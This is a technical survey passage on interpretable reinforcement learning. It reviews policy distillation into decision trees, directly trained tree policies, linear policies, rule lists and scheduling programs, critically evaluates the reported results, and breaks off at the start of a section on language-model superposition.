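Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses the fact that a teacher can often supply more than its preferred action. Many networks also estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on. Let V(s) be the return from following the teacher straight away. VIPER gives each state the weight

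V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

which is the return that the worst possible action would lose.

In cart-pole, a standard test task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Suppose the teacher's expected further return is 60. A wrong push reduces this to 59 when the pole is almost upright, because the next push can correct it, but to 5 when the pole is about to fall. The weights are the drops in return, 1 and 55.

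Suppose a leaf of the tree contains 40 upright states, in which the teacher pushes right, and 2 tilted ones, in which it pushes left. An ordinary tree predicts "right" and is wrong only twice, but those mistakes give a total loss of 2 × 55 = 110. Predicting "left" is wrong 40 times and gives a total loss of 40. VIPER therefore predicts "left", although this disagrees with the teacher on almost every state in the leaf.

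VIPER follows DAgger's rounds, except that it randomly resamples the examples before fitting each tree. A state with weight 55 is 55 times as likely to be drawn as a state with weight 1. VIPER then runs CART on the new sample, and after the last round it returns the best tree from all the rounds. If the teacher supplies only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q.

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a task in which the student that copies the teacher more accurately gets the lower return. This student disagrees with the teacher on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the episodes get longer, yet its return is zero. The other student disagrees on a constant share of steps, but its return is less than one point below the teacher's.

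Replacing the unweighted share of mistakes with the weighted loss removes the factor u from the bound. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover trees, however, because their loss isn't convex, and Bastani and colleagues call their use of CART a heuristic.

In 2018, VIPER produced decision trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that matched their teachers' perfect scores on cart-pole, a toy version of Pong and Atari Pong. The Atari Pong tree received object positions, not pixels. VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. They were meant to be verified by computer, and a tree of several hundred nodes is small enough for that, although no person could keep it in mind. The checking program found a starting position from which the toy Pong tree would miss the ball. After the researchers lengthened the paddle slightly, they could prove that the tree never loses.

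### Counting the cost of each action

VIPER weights every mistake as if the tree had picked the worst action. Suppose a state has three actions with Q-values of 60, 59 and 5. A tree that picks the second one loses 1 point, but VIPER weights the mistake as if it lost 55.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, instead fitted trees to the advantage of every action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is 0, −1 and −55 in this example. They aimed to use only recordings of the teacher. They added a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher so that small trees wouldn't lead to states too far from the recorded ones.

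Their test on Pong shows how much the student's own episodes can matter. With trees limited to size 80, VIPER scored −7.6 when it learned only from the teacher's games, while full VIPER and Li and colleagues' method both scored near the teacher's perfect 21.0. In a commercial fighting game, their tree averaged a return of 195.2, against 194.2 for the network and 187.7 for a tree trained by behavioural cloning. In a driving simulator, the figures were 16.0, 16.6 and 15.4 respectively. These gaps are small compared with the variation in the results.

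On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the cloned trees had average returns between −82 and −94, depending on their size. All of them beat the teacher's −102, but the teacher was weak. A network that other researchers used for the same task averaged −84.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, apply a similar idea to linear policies, which give each input one weight per action. They start from a lower bound on the change in return:

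student's return − teacher's return ≥ A − γ/(2(1 − γ)³) · D²

A is the average advantage of the student's actions in the states the teacher visits, γ is the discount factor, and D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The first term rewards actions that lead to high returns, and the second rewards imitating the teacher. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve both terms. Like the method for trees, it needs only a fixed set of the teacher's episodes and their Q-values.

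The bound is weak. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 495,000, so a D of just 0.01 allows a loss of about 50, when the highest possible return is 100 if rewards are at most 1 per step. In practice, Dispoto and colleagues replace the factor with a small weight that they choose themselves, so their algorithm uses an expression of the same form as the bound, but the guarantee no longer holds.

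They first tested it on a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions. The linear student came close to its teacher's return by imitation alone, and adding the advantage term made its return higher on average and steadier. The task favoured this term because several actions exerted the same force. Imitation penalises the student for choosing a different action from the teacher's even when the two are equivalent, whereas equivalent actions have the same advantage. On a version of Mountain Car, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, imitation alone was enough.

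In the third test, the teacher traded a financial asset using many inputs. The linear student's weights showed that it mostly followed one rule, which was to buy when the best current offers to buy had more volume than the best offers to sell, and to sell otherwise. Measures of feature importance for the teacher had not shown this. The rule was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs.

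### Losses on control tasks and robots

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten networks into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves each. They report average returns for the networks and the trees.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| MountainCar, continuous force | 94 | 94 |
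| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer (robot) | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On most of the simple tasks the trees lost little or no return, and on LunarLander the tree landed the craft better than the network it had copied. On two of the three simulated robots, the trees lost 44% and 54% of the return. A walking robot has to set the force at each of several joints at once, and a tree can output only as many combinations of forces as it has leaves. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on the number of leaves caused these losses.

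A tree may need fewer leaves if it can test more than one input at a time. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method whose trees can test the difference between two inputs as well as single inputs. In Pong, for example, a tree can test how far the ball is above the paddle. An ordinary tree can only approximate this comparison, as with the diagonal boundary across the unit square. INTERPRETER also drops inputs that never change, which reduced the number of inputs for the submarine game Seaquest from 172 to 54. It then converts the finished tree into a short Python program of if-else statements.

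On eight Atari games with lists of objects as input, programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the teacher on six. Kohler and colleagues call the results on the other two comparable, but also report that no program matched the teacher at Tennis. Ordinary trees didn't come close to the teachers, even with many nodes. On the robot tasks, INTERPRETER matched the teachers on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper.

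They also found that, for a given number of nodes, trees trained with and without VIPER's weights performed about equally well on Atari Pong, contrary to the 2018 result. They suggest several possible reasons, including poor Q-values from the teacher and the different form of the questions.

Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other methods, and gave INTERPRETER the highest marks for interpretability and trust. The researchers could also repair the programs by hand, which is a more practical sign of readability. Their Pong program relied on the position of the opponent's paddle. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in the one test that used it, and the program then worked against a stationary opponent without retraining. Seaquest gives no reward for bringing rescued divers to the surface, so neither the network nor the program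 did it reliably. Adding one line raised the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

### A comparison of 40,000 policies

These studies each cover one or two kinds of student. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds on eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games with lists of objects as input. The students were linear policies, ordinary trees and oblique trees (whose questions can combine inputs) with 4 to 128 nodes, and neural networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units. The teachers were existing networks from a public collection. Repeated runs of behavioural cloning, DAgger and the weighted version of DAgger that VIPER uses produced about 40,000 policies: 35,000 for classic control, 5,000 for the robots and 400 for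 Atari.

Behavioural cloning did worse than DAgger on both the classic tasks and the robots, as the bounds suggest. With the best training method, students almost always matched their teachers on the classic tasks, but on average they fell short on the robots and the Atari games.

To compare interpretability across kinds of policy, Kohler and colleagues measured how long a policy takes to pick one action and how many bytes its program takes up. They intended these as stand-ins for the two versions of simulatability, following one decision and reading the whole model. Raw measurements would be misleading because software libraries run large blocks of arithmetic at once, so a policy with many parameters takes about as long as one with few. They therefore "unfolded" each policy into a plain Python program that does one operation at a time. For Mountain Car, an unfolded linear policy computes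 a score for each of the three actions from the car's position and speed, then picks the action with the highest score.

Trees were faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. Similarly, the linear model with 40 weights was smaller but slower than the tree of 1,023 questions.

For each task, the researchers ran the best policy of each kind for 100 new episodes. The best compromise was a tree on Pong and a small network on LunarLander, whichever measure they used. On LunarLander, students could become simpler up to a point without losing return, while on Pong only policies below a certain complexity solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy to generalise. But complexity alone can't be the obstacle, since the teacher was a large network that played Pong well, and the larger students may have been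 poor copies of it.

No distilled policy solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, compared with 20 for Pong. The number of inputs was also by far the best predictor of how long a good policy takes to pick an action. Seaquest also has 18 possible actions, three times as many as Pong, so the number of inputs may not be the only difficulty. A readable policy may still be able to play the game, since all the trees came from CART, with few runs per game, and a tree trained directly on the reward might do better than one distilled from a neural policy.

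A tree can also "solve" a task without matching its teacher's return. The study set the threshold for HalfCheetah at 3,000, and Ringer and Tokic's tree easily exceeds it despite losing 44% of its teacher's return. Thresholds differ between papers, so their Walker2d tree, with a return of 1,815, solves the task by their own threshold of 1,500 but not by Kohler and colleagues' threshold of 2,000.

Kohler and colleagues measured the 40,000 policies without having people read any of them, because studies with people are expensive. They point out that their speed results agree with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. But people find it harder to multiply two decimals than to compare them, while a processor does both about equally easily. The largest student network for LunarLander, which has 8 inputs and 4 actions, has 484 adjustable numbers. Participants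 in Slack and colleagues' experiment couldn't reliably work through a network with three units per layer. The LunarLander result therefore shows that a small, fast network can land the craft, but not whether a person could follow how it does so.

### Pruning by re-running the policy

A distilled tree is often larger than it needs to be. On CartPole, Ringer and Tokic's trees grew to hundreds of leaves without a size limit, although a handful was enough. Ordinary pruning removes branches that contribute little to accuracy on a fixed data set. This is unreliable for a policy because removing a branch changes which states the policy reaches. Ringer and Tokic therefore run the policy again after each proposed cut and measure its return.

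Their method first counts how often the policy visits each node, then tries removing a batch of the least visited ones. If the return stays above a minimum, the method keeps the cut. If not, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes that matter. Some rarely visited nodes are essential, such as one used only when a pole is about to fall. The minimum return limits both the loss from a single cut and the total loss. After each cut, the method also merges neighbouring leaves that lead to the same action, which does not change the policy's behaviour.

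On most tasks, this method did better than limiting the tree's depth or cutting branches that were already nearly uniform. The return usually declined slowly at first and then collapsed once the tree became too small. Here are some of the steps for LunarLander with continuous thrust, where the network scores 262 and a return of 200 counts as solved:

| Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
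| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
| 33 | 194.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 31 | 168.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

The 32-leaf tree keeps 87% of the large tree's return with 3% of its leaves, and it outperforms trees nearly four times its size. Part of this result is probably luck. Returns on this task vary by about 90 to 160 points between episodes, so an average over 100 episodes would typically be off by 9 to 16 points, and the best of many such averages tends to be too high. A fair estimate would require running the chosen tree on new episodes, as in Kohler and colleagues' comparison.

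Ringer and Tokic measured interpretability only by the number of leaves, and they note that a larger tree with familiar inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one. Their method records every cut and its measured effect on the return. An engineer who needs a tree smaller than the 32-leaf one can look up which branches the next cuts removed and decide whether the landings those cuts spoiled matter.

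## Can an interpretable policy be trained directly on the reward?

Distillation looks for the tree that agrees most often with its teacher, which isn't always the tree with the highest return. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) shows this with a grid of four squares. The agent's coordinates, x and y, are each 0.5 or 1.5. The goal is the bottom right square, where every action earns 1 and leaves the agent in place. Actions elsewhere earn nothing. A tree with a single test is optimal if it goes right when x is at most 1 and down otherwise.

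A teacher that goes left in the goal can also be optimal, since all actions there earn the same reward. Such a teacher uses three different actions, but a tree with one question has only two leaves. The teacher spends most of its time in the goal, so the tree that agrees with it most often is "if x is at most 1, go right, otherwise go left". An agent that follows this tree from the top right square alternates between moving left and right and never reaches the goal. The optimal tree disagrees with the teacher in the goal, but this doesn't lower its reward.

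Kohler and colleagues trained teachers that broke ties between equally good actions either at random or always in the same order. DAgger and VIPER, which distill a teacher into a tree, found an optimal one-question tree less often when the teacher used the fixed order. With exact values, VIPER would give the goal no weight, because all actions there are equally good, but a trained teacher only estimates these values. Training the tree directly on the reward would avoid this dependence on how a teacher breaks ties.

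### Soft questions and hard questions

Training a neural policy relies on small changes to its weights causing small changes in its behaviour. In a decision tree, slightly moving the cut-off in one of the questions usually changes no action, and occasionally changes one abruptly, so the training algorithm has no gradient to follow.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) replaces the tree's yes-or-no questions with soft ones. Each node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and uses it to split the decision between two branches, for example 70% down one and 30% down the other. The policy blends the leaves in these proportions, so it changes smoothly with the weights. After training, the researchers harden the tree so that each node uses only the input with the largest weight and sends the whole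 decision down one branch.

Hardening can change the policy a lot. Suppose a node in a pole-balancing tree favours pushing right when 0.6 × angle + 0.5 × speed is above zero, and the hardened node pushes right when the angle is above zero. If the angle is −0.1 and the speed is 0.5, the sum is 0.19, so the soft node favours pushing right but the hardened node pushes left. The hardened tree may perform poorly because training improved the soft tree without evaluating the hardened one.

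*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which uses hard yes-or-no questions in its decision tree throughout training.

1. SYMPOL starts with a full tree of seven layers, which has 127 questions. For each question it stores a score and a cut-off for every input, and the question uses the input with the highest score.
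2. The agent answers every question with yes or no. If the input is 0.4 and the cut-off is 0.5, SYMPOL applies the logistic curve to the difference of −0.1, gets 0.475 and rounds it to 0, which means "no".
3. When SYMPOL adjusts the tree, it calculates the slope as if the rounding had not happened. At this point the logistic curve has a slope of about 0.25, so training can push the cut-off up or down. Researchers call this a straight-through gradient. SYMPOL handles the choice of input in the same way.
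4. A standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) determines the direction of the push. It makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected, and it limits how much a single update can change the policy.
5. The expected return comes from a second model, the critic, which is an ordinary neural network. The critic can be a black box because the finished agent doesn't use it.
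6. After training, SYMPOL removes questions that earlier answers have already settled.

Training trees this way is unstable because a change to the first question can send every state down a different path. Marton and colleagues therefore let the agent take more steps between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times as many as at the start, and average each update over more examples.

### SYMPOL's returns

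The table gives average returns over five training runs with five test episodes each. The distilled trees have up to eight layers of questions.

| Task | Neural policy | SYMPOL | Distilled tree | Hardened soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 | −205 |
| MountainCar, continuous force | 95 | 94 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −1,343 |
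| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −150 | −221 |

SYMPOL matches the neural policy on CartPole and comes close on Acrobot and MountainCar, but it fails on LunarLander. Much of that loss is probably due to optimisation error rather than the form of the model. Ringer and Tokic's larger distilled tree solved LunarLander, and their pruned tree with 32 leaves solved the version with continuous thrust. SYMPOL's tree can have 128 leaves, so good trees of about the right size seem to exist.

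Ringer and Tokic's results also make SYMPOL's lead over distillation less impressive. Their distilled tree scored −207 on Pendulum, far above the −854 in the table and above SYMPOL's −323. Some of the difference may come from their larger trees and better teachers, but a bank or factory choosing between the two approaches would want to compare SYMPOL with the best distillation.

Marton and colleagues emphasise that SYMPOL loses no information between training and use. They measured the gap in return between the trained policy and the policy finally applied. It was about 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations for distilled and hardened trees and close to zero for SYMPOL. This is an advantage, but it follows from the design, because SYMPOL applies the same tree that it trains. A tree with no gap can still perform badly, as on LunarLander.

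SYMPOL did better in small grid worlds, where inputs are categories such as "wall" or "lava" and testing one input at a time often works well. On the larger of two versions of LavaGap, a task in which the agent has to find the opening in a strip of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the neural policy 0.760. These scores are averages over only five training runs, so the gap may come from a single failed run of the neural policy. Four runs at 0.95 and one at 0 would also average 0.76. On another task, where the agent needs a key to open a door, SYMPOL, the neural policy and the distilled trees all scored about 0.96.

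SYMPOL's trees had 50.5 nodes on average, or roughly 25 questions and 26 leaves. Distilled trees with up to eight layers had 292. Few people could memorise 25 questions, but they fit on a page, and a tree's main idea can be stated much more briefly. Marton and colleagues summarise their tree for MountainCar in one sentence, saying that it accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving. The other questions mostly determine how hard to accelerate.

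### An agent that followed the wall

In a grid world called DistShift, the agent has to walk around some lava to a goal in the top right corner. SYMPOL and the other methods all solved it consistently. When Marton and colleagues read SYMPOL's tree, they found that the agent had learned to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. They found no sign that it was looking for the goal. In the training grid, this route happens to end at the goal.

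The researchers then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. This failure, in which an agent stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal, is called goal misgeneralisation. The neural policies failed in the same way, although their training returns had shown no sign of a problem. Marton and colleagues retrained SYMPOL with the goal and lava in random positions. The new tree included tests of the goal's position, and the agent reached the goal in the changed grids.

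As with the Pong agent that watched its opponent's paddle, reading the policy revealed a shortcut that its score didn't show. This shortcut was fairly easy to find, though, because DistShift was built to test whether agents generalise, so the researchers knew what to look for. Moving the goal would also have revealed the fault without a tree. Nor does the example favour SYMPOL over distillation. Distilled trees scored slightly higher on DistShift, at 0.95 against SYMPOL's 0.94, and if a distilled tree replaces its teacher, people can also read the policy that is actually acting.

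### Questions as actions

SYMPOL users must choose the tree's depth in advance. In 2021, Nicholay Topin and colleagues proposed the iterative bounding MDP, which lets the agent choose how many tests to run on the current state. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task with states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

In an iterative bounding MDP, the agent's actions include tests of the state's features. In the four-square grid, the agent begins each decision with only the information that x and y both lie between 0 and 2. It can move, or it can test whether x is at most 1. If the answer is yes, the bounds on x narrow to 0 and 1. The test earns its own reward, ζ, and leaves the agent where it is. Once the agent moves, the bounds return to 0 and 2.

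Starting at the top left, an agent with the optimal tree behaves like this:

| Turn | True position | What the agent knows | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left | nothing | ask whether x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 2 | top left | x ≤ 1 | go right | 0 |
| 3 | top right | nothing | ask whether x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 4 | top right | x > 1 | go down | 0 |
| 5 | goal | nothing | ask whether x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 6 | goal | x > 1 | go down | 1 |

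A rule that picks an action from the bounds alone is a decision tree. Each question is a node, and each move is a leaf. The reward ζ controls the size of the tree, much as λ did for GOSDT. In this grid, each question takes a turn that the agent could have used to collect a reward in the goal. If ζ is zero or negative, the best tree therefore has no questions and always makes the same move. If ζ is between 0 and 1, the one-question tree is best. If ζ is above 1, the agent does best by asking questions forever.

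### Why learning the tree is hard

The agent must not see its true coordinates when it chooses an action. If it did, it would have no reason to ask questions, and its policy wouldn't be a tree. Kohler and colleagues point out that this makes the task partially observable, meaning that part of the state is hidden. An agent can normally make up for hidden information by remembering what it saw earlier, but a tree can't, because it starts again from the first question at every move. Training the tree therefore means finding the best memoryless policy for a partially observable task, which is NP-hard in general even when the task's rules are fully known.

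The usual learning algorithms also become less reliable. Q-learning, for example, estimates the return from each action in each state. When the agent doesn't know which square it is on, it has to give "go right" a single value, even though the move is good on the bottom left square and useless on the top right. This value is an average that depends on how often the agent visits each square. Whenever the policy changes, those visits change, and so do the values the agent had already learned.

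Another difficulty is that a random policy can earn a higher return than the tree the researchers want. With ζ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formulas in Kohler and colleagues' paper give an expected return of about 74 for the one-question tree and about 50 for always going right. Choosing between "right" and "down" with equal probability gets about 98, since it soon leads to the goal and uses no turns on questions. Algorithms that learn action probabilities may therefore move away from the desired tree.

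Kohler and colleagues tried six algorithms on the grid, with 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1 and 100 runs for each value. Three of the algorithms could use the true coordinates during training but not afterwards. All six most often returned a tree with no questions. At ζ = 0.5, ordinary Q-learning did so almost every time. Access to the coordinates helped Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa find the optimal tree more often, but still not reliably.

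The researchers then tried hundreds of combinations of settings at ζ = 0.5, with a million training steps per run. Q-learning found the optimal tree in 3% of runs, but it found an optimal policy in 50% of runs when the policy could see the coordinates. The 50% figure includes runs with poor settings, which is probably why it isn't higher for such a simple task.

A second experiment supports their diagnosis. They replaced the grid with a classification task in which the agent labels four points, and the next point is random whatever label it chose. The same algorithms now consistently found the best one-question tree. As with the bank's applicants, the policy does not influence which states come next, so the averages no longer shift as it learns.

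Topin and colleagues reported that their method matched distillation on CartPole with trees of at most two layers. Kohler and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. On a version with a maximum return of 200, the best settings they found averaged 139 with PPO and 53 with a deep form of Q-learning. Single runs sometimes produced good trees, with returns of up to 175. But the most common trees were useless, for example because they always pushed in the same direction, and scored about 10. A typical distilled tree scored 185, and the best scored 200. Topin and colleagues didn't explain how they limited tree depth, so Kohler and colleagues had to guess. A difference in this step could explain part of the discrepancy.

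They conclude that researchers should work on distillation or on trees of fixed shape, such as SYMPOL's, rather than on iterative bounding. But their experiments don't show that all direct training fails for the same reason. SYMPOL's tree receives the true inputs and runs all its tests within one move, so its failure on LunarLander needs another explanation, perhaps the instability that Marton and colleagues tried to reduce.

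### Optimal trees for mazes

The four-square grid has an optimal tree that learning algorithms usually miss. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that much larger mazes also have optimal trees of modest depth. Their mazes have d dimensions and k obstacles, each a rectangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The agent moves one unit at a time along one axis and aims to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. For every such maze, some optimal policy is a tree of depth O(log k + 2^d), meaning at most a constant times (log k + 2^d).

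In two dimensions, the proof extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines cut the maze into cells, and no obstacle covers only part of a cell. The agent can't move diagonally, so many routes between two points are equally short. Mansour and colleagues use this to show that one of the shortest routes always goes to a corner of the agent's cell and then from corner to corner. Although the maze has infinitely many positions, an ordinary shortest-path algorithm only has to search the corners, whose number grows with k².

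The tree first finds the agent's cell by repeatedly halving the range of possible lines, then compares the cell's corners. Suppose the agent is at (x, y), one corner is at (0, 0) and 12 moves from the goal, and another is at (10, 0) and 6 moves from the goal. The first corner is at least as good if x + y + 12 ≤ (10 − x) + y + 6, or x ≤ 2. Each comparison is a linear test like this, and a two-dimensional cell needs three.

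With 100 obstacles, there are at most 201 lines in each direction. Finding the cell takes about eight tests per axis, so the agent can choose its move after about 19 tests. The tree is easy to follow by this measure, but the lines can form more than 40,000 cells, each with at least one leaf, so nobody could read the whole policy. In ten dimensions, a single cell can have 1,024 corners to compare, and some tests may combine several coordinates.

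Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by tree depth alone, so they can say that mazes have no trade-off. Their claim holds for someone who wants to follow one decision, at least in two or three dimensions, but not for an engineer who wants to check the entire policy, unless a much smaller tree exists. They don't claim that their tree is the smallest, and they leave open whether the depth can be reduced.

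The theorem also assumes a complete map of the maze, and the algorithm constructs the tree from that map without learning from rewards. The theorem therefore proves that restricting the policy to such trees causes no approximation error, but it doesn't help an agent that has to discover the maze by walking through it. The same policy remains optimal if every move has the same fixed probability of failing and leaving the agent in place.

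### Linear policies

Even simpler formulas can do well on simulated robots, where distilled trees often lose much of the return. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear policies for walking and swimming robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In these policies, the force at each joint is a weighted sum of the inputs.

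Their algorithm makes a small random change to all the weights, runs the robot once with the change added and once with it subtracted, and moves the weights towards whichever version got the higher return. It repeats this with many random changes. The algorithm doesn't compute a gradient through the policy, so it avoids the difficulty that SYMPOL's straight-through gradient is meant to solve. The linear policies learned in about as few simulated steps as the best neural methods of the time. However, results varied widely between runs, and neural policies have since reached higher returns on some of these robots.

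A linear policy isn't always easy to read. HalfCheetah has 17 inputs and 6 joints, so its linear policy has 102 weights. The humanoid robot has 376 inputs and 17 joints, which gives 6,392 weights, about twice as many as the bank's neural network. An engineer can see which inputs increase the force at one knee, but the weights don't directly show how all the joints work together over time to produce the robot's gait.

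Another approach is to estimate the return as a linear function of features and pick the action with the highest estimate. Each weight shows how much a feature adds to the expected return. In *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025) use this for business decisions, where companies often have records of past decisions but can't experiment freely. They warn that a linear formula can lead to poor decisions when the true relationship is more complicated.

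Suppose a shop chooses discounts using the estimate 3 × customer loyalty + 2 × discount. The largest discount gets the highest estimate for every customer, because loyalty adds the same amount whichever discount the shop chooses. To treat customers differently, the shop has to add a term that multiplies loyalty by discount, or use separate weights for each discount. GAMs needed the same kind of added term to predict the hallway light.

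Extra terms make the formula longer, so some methods shorten it with Lasso, which penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. Yi and colleagues note that a penalty that is too weak leaves irrelevant features in the formula, while one that is too strong removes features that matter. Finding the right strength usually means training the policy many times, but their method adjusts it automatically. They report returns at least as good as those of competing methods in simulations and on data from Kuaishou, a video platform, and Taobao, a shopping site.

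### Rule lists

An algorithm can also search through short rules and keep those that earn the most. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, do this with evolution. Their algorithm starts with 200 random lists of if-then rules, plays five episodes with each, and gives each list the score

average return − λ × number of conditions

It then produces new lists by slightly changing the best ones or joining parts of two of them. It also keeps an archive of the best list of each length, so a user can choose how much to read. For CartPole, it found a single rule that reached the maximum return of 500: push right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise push left.

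| Task | Evolved list | Return of the list | Return of a neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 rule, 2 conditions | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCar | 5 rules, 7 conditions | −88.7 | −108.2 |
| Acrobot | 3 rules, 7 conditions | −75.1 | −94.2 |

The lists are simpler than these counts suggest. The first Acrobot rule never applies, because it requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, and the last rule picks the same action as the default. That leaves one rule with two conditions. In practice, the five MountainCar rules also reduce to one, which pushes the car right if it is moving right and left otherwise, the same idea as in SYMPOL's tree. The search stopped after seven generations, before the penalty had removed the useless rules, but a reader can remove them in a few minutes.

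The returns in the table are less certain. They come from single or "typical" runs, and the best of 200 lists, each tested on only five episodes, probably scored well partly by luck. The neural policy was also weak compared with Marton and colleagues' network, which scored −72 on Acrobot. The lists are good evidence that these three tasks have very short solutions, so they are poor tests of a trade-off.

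### Programs for factory schedules

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies a similar search to a harder problem, job-shop scheduling. Each job is a series of operations on particular machines, and a factory wants to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as "do the shortest operation first". The paper's system, ProRL, writes a program that decides which of five such rules to apply at each step.

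The program consists of nested if-else statements. Each condition is a weighted sum of five measures, such as the share of machines that are free. ProRL changes the structure of the program at random, tunes the weights of each new version, and keeps the best program. It judges a program only by when the last job finishes. One of its programs works like this:

- If 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, choose the job with the most work remaining.
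- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Otherwise, choose the shortest operation.

AM and AO are the shares of available machines and operations, and the other three measure how evenly work is spread. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the factory prioritises the job with the most work left. If ST rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133 and the second is 0.307, so the factory prioritises the job with the fewest operations left.

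The next table shows how much longer each method's schedules took than the best known ones. The "neural rule picker" chooses among the same five dispatching rules as ProRL. "Best neural scheduler" gives the best result that Hu and colleagues quote for networks that build or improve schedules directly.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Neural rule picker | ProRL | Best neural scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
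| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

ProRL clearly beats the neural rule picker, so replacing the network with a readable program did not reduce performance here. Hu and colleagues attribute ProRL's advantage to the reward arriving only at the end of a schedule. PPO, which trains the network, has to estimate how much each earlier choice contributed, while ProRL compares finished schedules. However, the best neural schedulers do better than ProRL on the two smaller problems. Part of that gap may come from the restriction to five dispatching rules and not from the form of the program.

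ProRL also trains a new program for each scheduling problem, which takes 10,000 practice schedules and about 22 minutes. Its results therefore don't show how well one program would handle problems it wasn't trained on. With only 100 practice schedules, which took less than a minute, ProRL's gap on the 15 × 15 problems was 13.6%, still smaller than the rule picker's.

Hu and colleagues limit programs to a depth of four because larger ones are hard to understand. They prove that, under some assumptions, the loss from using a program shrinks exponentially with its depth. But each extra level can double the number of conditions. A program with four levels can have up to 15 conditions and 90 numbers, and one with eight levels can have up to 255 conditions and 1,530 numbers. To follow even the two-condition program above, a factory worker has to multiply and add ten decimals. Hu and colleagues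 had a language model, ChatGPT-4.1, explain their programs in plain words. A worker who relies on one of these explanations without checking it against the program is again trusting a post hoc explanation.

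## What does it cost to make a language model interpretable?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Researchers usually measure its performance by its pretraining loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 86% gives 0.15.

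Some people want to follow the computation inside the network, while others would settle for following the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Each goal has its own trade-off with performance, and making the written reasoning readable doesn't make the computation readable.

### Superposition

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little from looking at a single neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across several neurons.

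For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with these patterns:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark | 1 | 0 |
| Bracket | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Number | −0.5 | −0.87 |

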